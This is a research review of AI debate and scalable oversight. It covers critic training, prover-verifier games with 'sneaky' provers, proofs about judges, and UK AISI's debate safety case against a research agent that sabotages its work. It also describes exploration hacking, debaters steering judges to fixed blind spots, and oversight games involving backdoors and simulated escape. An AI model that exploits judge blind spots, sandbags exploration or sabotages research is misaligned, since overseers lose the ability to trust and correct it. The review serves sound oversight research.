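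*Seq@K* (2026) compared revision after feedback with independent retries. On tasks graded against a list of criteria, critiques by a model that hadn't seen the list repaired about as many faults as independent retries, while critiques by a model that had seen it repaired many more. But on programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher when told only that its code had failed than with independent retries, because it could often work out the reason itself. So a critique's text has the most room to earn a reward when it contains something the reviser couldn't easily have discovered alone.

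Some systems give a critic no credit when its feedback leads to no visible improvement. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic for detecting sarcasm, treats such feedback as neutral to discourage generic advice. But this means it also treats a sound critique as neutral if its frozen reviser ignores it.

### Timid and aggressive critics

Even a responsive reviser can teach a critic bad habits. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained critics using only the correctness of a fixed model's revisions. They tried three rewards:

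- 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong
- the change in correctness from the first answer to the revised one
- 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong

With either of the first two rewards, the critic became too conservative. It protected right answers but didn't get much better at getting wrong ones corrected. These two rewards differ only by the correctness of the first answer, which is the same for every critique of that answer, so it makes sense that they had similar effects. With the last reward, the critic became too aggressive. It got more wrong answers fixed but also caused right answers to be changed to wrong ones.

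A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that when the critic objects, the reviser fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 50% of right ones, and that when the critic approves, nothing changes. If the critic thinks an answer has probability *p* of being right, the simple reward for a right revision favours objecting only when

0.3(1 − *p*) > 0.5*p*

which means *p* must be below 0.375. The critic should therefore approve an answer that it thinks is 55% likely to be wrong. With the 0.2 reward for keeping a right answer, the right-hand side shrinks to 0.1*p*, and objecting pays whenever *p* is below 0.75. The critic should then attack an answer that it thinks is 70% likely to be right. Either way, the reviser's habits and the reward formula decide what the critic says, and its honest opinion comes second.

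Xi and colleagues solved much of this by first rewarding the critic for judging the original answer correctly. They then added a reward for correct revisions while keeping a smaller reward for correct verdicts. With Qwen2.5-7B on the MATH problems, accuracy was 45.7% without a critic, 53.9% with CTRL (an earlier method that rewards the critic only through revisions) and 58.4% with the new method. The critic's verdicts were correct 85.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% under CTRL. As in *RefCritic*, much of the benefit seems to come from a reward that doesn't depend on the reviser.

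Another option is to train the reviser, as Xi and colleagues did when they fine-tuned theirs to follow critiques before freezing it. However, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow wrong ones too. If a critic were trained with such a reviser, its bad advice would have as much effect as its good advice.

In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to revise their answers only when they should. A model answers a science question, receives a stock comment that challenges the answer, supports it or asks for a check, and then answers again. The reward is 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for abandoning a right answer. Average accuracy after the comment rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, although part of this gain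 came from a separate module that settles the final answer.

But the stock comments contained no information about the question. The model could learn to recheck its work and ignore the comment's tone, but it got no practice telling a sound objection from a bluff. Xu and colleagues didn't train a critic, and if one were trained against this reviser, the content of its critiques might still make little difference.

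### Solutions that a small model can check

A developer can train the solver to write solutions that are easier to check, instead of having a critic explain difficult ones. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this with school-level mathematics and models from the GPT-4 family. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct.

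In its helpful role, the prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role, it should write convincing solutions with wrong answers. In each round, the researchers train the verifier on solutions from earlier provers to rank correct solutions above wrong ones, then train a new prover against it.

The prover's reward depends on *V*′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role:

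*R* = *V*′ if *V*′ > 0 and the answer fits the role

*R* = −*V*′ if *V*′ > 0 and the answer does not fit the role

*R* = −1 if *V*′ ≤ 0

Suppose a helpful prover writes four solutions with *V*′ equal to 2, 1, −1 and −2, and only the first is wrong. Their rewards are −2, 1, −1 and −1. Only the second solution, which is correct and more convincing than average, earns a positive reward. The last two are correct but failed to convince the verifier, and their negative rewards give the prover a reason to make its work clearer.

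For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became the most accurate prover, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

By the end of training, the helpful prover's solutions were right much more often and about as easy to check as at the start. The helpful prover was still less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call the legibility tax. The verifier generally became harder to fool, and the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. People also found the later sneaky solutions harder to judge, but this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

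Training against a small model made solutions easier for people to check, which was surprising because nobody had rewarded the prover for helping people. This supports using small models as stand-ins for human judges, at least for work this simple. A small verifier trained to recognise correct solutions may also be a better stand-in than the untrained judges, whose verdicts depended on the order of the arguments.

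### How large the gap can be

The verifier's size, which Kirchner and colleagues measured by the computing power used in its initial training, mattered at both extremes. Training went similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read.

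A verifier as large as the prover didn't work well either. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier didn't get harder to fool in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work, and that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They didn't tune the training settings separately for each size, so poor settings could also explain the failures.

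Among the verifier sizes that worked, larger ones were safer. After the first round of training, newly trained sneaky provers given up to 8,000 steps couldn't find a way to fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had a thousandth, some of them still succeeded until the fifth round. These limits may not apply to the frozen judges used in debate training, because this verifier learned from known answers in every round.

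### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could make its reasoning readable. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a smaller Qwen verifier. They first trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions convincingly without changing the answers, along with a sneaky translator that argued for wrong answers.

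The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%, so translating them reduced accuracy very little. A prover trained in the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. That gap is much wider than the one in the original experiment, which Kim and Lee put at 60% against 80%. They acknowledge that their ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof.

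The translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check them more easily. The translator also has to keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, as it was for 43% of the test problems. A clearer explanation of a wrong answer is useful only if it makes the mistake easier to find, so a test with people would have to measure how easily they find mistakes separately from how readily they accept right answers.

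## What the safety arguments for debate assume about the judge

Kirchner and colleagues could train their small verifier on known answers. For questions without known answers, the case for using debate rests on mathematical arguments, which assume that the judge is right about whatever the debaters finally ask it to decide.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

The main theoretical result in Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper concerns a judge limited to polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in a class called P. If a model gives it solutions to check, it can also settle the problems in NP, such as whether a very large sudoku has a solution. Further turns of argument and reply let it settle harder problems. When the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, two perfect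 debaters can lead the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes, including perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

One example in the paper is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 32 primes below 128, when there are really 31. She then has to give a count for each half of the range. To keep her total, she says 18 for the numbers below 64 and 14 for the rest. The first count is right and the second is one too many, so Bob disputes the second. Alice splits that range in the same way, and Bob again picks the half with the wrong count. After seven splits, Alice has to claim that a particular number is prime, perhaps 91. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins.

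The judge only had to add pairs of numbers and test one number at the end. For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take 100 splits, while a judge working alone would have to test 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. Alice can't win with a false total, so her best strategy is to give the true one.

All of this requires the judge to know that 91 is not prime, and many people would think it is. Alice chooses where to put her lie, so if she knows that the judge thinks 91 is prime, she can steer every debate about the total to that number and win. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies.

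### How little the judge has to read

Human judges have limited time, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits the judge must look up in the question and the transcript to decide correctly. For essentially every problem that debate can solve efficiently, that number grows only with the logarithm of the question's size.

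The proof uses a technique called cross-examination. Alice writes out her computation with every intermediate result. Bob either accepts it or names one step that doesn't follow. The judge reads which step Bob named, then looks up its result and its two inputs. If the computation has *s* steps, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, which is about 23 for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. This bound can't be improved much, because the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits when the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question.

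The theory takes each human answer as given. Li and colleagues, for example, treat human judgment as a black box and try to consult it as rarely as possible. Their theorems show how far debate can extend that judgment, but they don't establish that it is right.

Consulting the judge less often also makes each answer matter more, and a debater chooses which question the judge must answer. Suppose Alice has written out a million correct steps, and the judge gets one step in 10,000 wrong. If the mistakes are random, a dishonest Bob wins one time in 10,000 whichever step he disputes. But if the judge has the same error rate because certain steps fool it every time, about 100 of Alice's steps will do so, and Bob needs to find only one of them to win.

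### Random mistakes and repeated ones

Asking the judge the same question repeatedly corrects only its random errors. If a judge has a 60% chance of being right each time it considers a question, the majority of 101 independent verdicts will be right about 98% of the time. If it is always right on 60% of questions and always wrong on the other 40%, the majority will be right on only 60% of questions, no matter how many times it is asked. Training doesn't remove these consistent errors either, and the experiments with biased checkers showed that a learner can find and exploit them.

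A jury can correct its members' repeated errors if those errors differ from member to member. Suppose three judges are each right about 80% of questions, and no two are wrong about the same question. The majority is then always right, because two judges outvote the one that is wrong. If all three are wrong about the same questions, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than a single judge.

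AI juries tend to be closer to the second case. *SLMJury* (2026) compared ten three-member panels drawn from five strong small judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. Choosing members whose mistakes differ might help more, but this would require knowing in advance which questions each member gets wrong.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases where an AI judge called Jev was confidently wrong. The median verdict of a panel of three larger language models matched Jev's answer in 82 of them. Some of these may be mistakes in the answer key, which would make all the judges look wrong together. Still, a developer couldn't have used disagreement within the panel to find Jev's errors. Voting did help the groups of three people in Carro and colleagues' experiments, so combining judgments may work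 better with people than with models, at least when the people judge independently.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. Debate training is supposed to make the agent honest, which in the sketch means giving correct answers.

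The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by changing its behaviour.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further debate training during use keeps that share small.
4. In this setting, so few errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The judge matters most directly for the second claim. UK AISI compares debate with an imaginary process, far too large to run, that would write out every possible argument and counter-argument and have a judge rule on every line. Debate has to give nearly the same answers as this process, and the process has to be right for most tasks.

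The judge in the sketch is a model that simulates people, so people's rulings must not have too much systematic error, and the simulation must not add too much more. Trial debates on mathematics could measure the error in people's rulings, but the results might not carry over to subjects without known answers. UK AISI doesn't know how much systematic error would be too much, and it expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

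A judge that is right about every final step could still miss a trick that spans several steps. For example, a debater might use a word in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense in the next, and each subclaim may look fine to a judge that sees only that one. Cross-examination avoids this problem, but prover–estimator debate, the sketch's example, does not.

### What an uninformative judge would break

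UK AISI's sketch sets random errors aside because they "should wash out over the course of training". That is reasonable if the judge favours right answers at least slightly. But a judge that decides at random also has no systematic error, and once its errors average out, there is nothing left to learn from. The sketch therefore needs a judge that is informative as well as unbiased.

A judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with what either debater writes would also undermine the evidence for the other claims. The table shows how this would affect four parts of the argument.

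| Part of the argument | Support in the sketch | With an uninformative judge |
|---|---|---|
| Training has converged | Further training brings diminishing returns | There are no returns from the start |
| Alice isn't avoiding strategies that would earn more | Training Bob further doesn't lower Alice's reward | Nothing Bob learns can lower it |
| Equilibrium play is honest | A proof that assumes good human input | Every strategy earns the same, so dishonest ones are equilibria too |
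| Honesty lasts during use | Debate training continues | Training doesn't correct any drift |

The second row concerns exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids some strategies so that training won't reinforce them. UK AISI has several ideas for ruling this out but doesn't yet know how to do it reliably. It also points out that more exploration won't necessarily help if the reward is bad. With an uninformative judge the problem is harder to notice, because the first two checks in the table would come out well. (UK AISI would also look at whether the outputs seem roughly reasonable, which might catch the worst cases.)

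Diminishing returns alone are weak evidence of convergence, because the Gemini proposer's accuracy levelled off under debate below what it reached with an answer key. A developer could strengthen the evidence by first showing that the judge rewards sound objections more than bluffs.

The fourth claim is mostly about the setting, so it doesn't depend on the judge in the same way as the first three. But it requires a numerical error rate, which those three are supposed to provide.

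The sketch adds a stricter check for the agent's finished papers. A separately trained version of the model debates each paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper has a 30% chance of passing each debate, it passes five independent ones about 0.2% of the time, but a false paper that exploits a fixed blind spot in the judge passes all five.

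UK AISI acknowledges that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind, and it leaves some of the boxes for evidence empty. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general. It argues that the term comes from industries where a safety case guides decisions about hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment safety cases mostly justify a system that already exists. The debate sketch partly answers this criticism by continuing training during use. But that training relies on the same judge, so it wouldn't reveal a blind spot that the original training missed.

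### Can anyone judge the research?

UK AISI limits the sketch to AI research partly because it expects people to have less systematic bias there. Many important judgments in research also can't be checked against a known answer.

Baig, Joren and Benton tested one such judgment in *TASTE* (August 2026) by having models pick the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, 60% is slightly less than two standard errors above chance, so that model might have been guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

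Taken at face value, the AI judge's 60% corresponds to a Youden index of 0.2, and the human judges' 77% to 0.54. By the earlier sampling formula, a model learning from the AI judge would need about 48 verdicts on better proposals and 48 on worse ones to tell them apart reliably. With human judges, it would need about five of each. These estimates assume that the experts' labels are right and that the judge's mistakes are random enough to average out.

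Sabotage, the threat in UK AISI's sketch, is also hard to spot. Yudelson and colleagues found little or no benefit from debate on a benchmark where people had already struggled to tell sabotaged research code from the original. They had more success when many AI agents worked in parallel, each investigating one specific way the code might have been sabotaged. Compared with a lone judge, this method was about nine percentage points more likely to rank a sabotaged project as more suspicious than a clean one, although the difference was within the noise. Like the prime-counting debate, it gives each checker a narrower question, but it doesn't rely on an opponent to choose the question.

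Human judges have biases that a debater could learn to use. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates about a set of stories and could explain their verdicts in their own words. The researchers recorded what evidence each judge relied on, whether they mentioned that an argument was playing on a bias, what they thought the task was, and whether they sounded unsure. Only the kind of evidence was related to accuracy. Judges who relied on physical or concrete details tended to be right more often, though the samples were small and some stories were harder than others. Judges who noticed an appeal to bias were no more accurate, so warning judges about manipulation may not help much. UK AISI's suggestion to let debaters block the types of claim that people tend to get wrong looks more promising.

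AI systems are also better than people at persuading people. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), which covered almost 19,000 conversations, AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The advantage seems to have come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the experts could be as persuasive as an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

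These conversations had no opposing AI, so they resemble consultancy more than debate, where both sides would have the same advantage. The study also measured persuasion rather than error. But a human judge might need the same protection from long arguments as the judge in the Gemini experiments.

### When the debaters pull further ahead

The theorems hold even if the debaters are vastly more capable than the judge, as long as the judge can still check the last step. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures what happens with real models as the gap widens. Language models of different abilities play four games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini". In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdinis. The other three games involve finding the secret killer in Mafia, spotting a backdoor in a program, and stopping an AI from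 escaping in a simulated crisis.

Engels and colleagues gave each model an Elo rating for each role and compared it with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rise steadily, and flatten again once the model plays as well as the game allows. The first flat stretch resembles the capability floor that Elasky and colleagues proposed for judges.

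In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' rating hardly changed with their ability, which makes sense because a stronger debater also faced a stronger opponent. Results were similar on two other question sets, but on a fourth, BoolQ, ability made little difference in either role. Where this pattern holds, a developer gains more from improving the judge than it loses when the debaters improve.

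Engels and colleagues then used the ratings to calculate how often a weak but trusted model could oversee a much stronger one. The trusted model can do this directly or through a chain, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. Every link has to hold. They assumed a gap of 400 Elo points, which means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. With the best number of steps, oversight succeeded this often:

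| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate did much better than the other games, but it still failed nearly half the time, which is far too often for a safety case. Success rates fall further as the gap grows.

The forecast may even be optimistic for debate training. The debaters were existing models that hadn't practised on the judge, and Engels and colleagues assumed they would argue against each other in earnest. If debaters learned a judge's blind spots, their rating would probably start to rise with ability, and the favourable pattern would disappear. But the calculation also leaves out training the judge, which helped in some of the experiments described earlier.

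### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of superintelligent AI. Irving was by then chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning such systems. gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records that they began by taking turns to state beliefs the other might reject. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving indicated strong disagreement.

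Yudkowsky's objection doesn't depend on the details of any protocol. If he is right, a better judge wouldn't be enough, because the same institutions would still have to measure the judge's blind spots, notice when a model had learned to exploit one, and hold back a system whose safety case had gaps. A safety case like UK AISI's lists what they should check, but it doesn't ensure that they act on the results.

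Irving disagrees despite his doubts about existing methods. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, he said that "none of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale", and that AI development should already be slowing down. He argued that theory and small, carefully designed experiments can reveal obstacles before models become strong enough to run into them, and can help developers choose between algorithms. His main example is obfuscated arguments, a problem that he says still has no good solution.

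He also warned against reading too much into current debate experiments. People can argue for hours and exchange dozens of points, but models' accuracy drops sharply after a few turns. In an online comment, Irving added that most oversight experiments since the original work on obfuscated arguments have been too underpowered to detect the problem. A judge's success in two-turn exchanges may therefore be weak evidence of how it would handle a long argument that neither debater can fully check.
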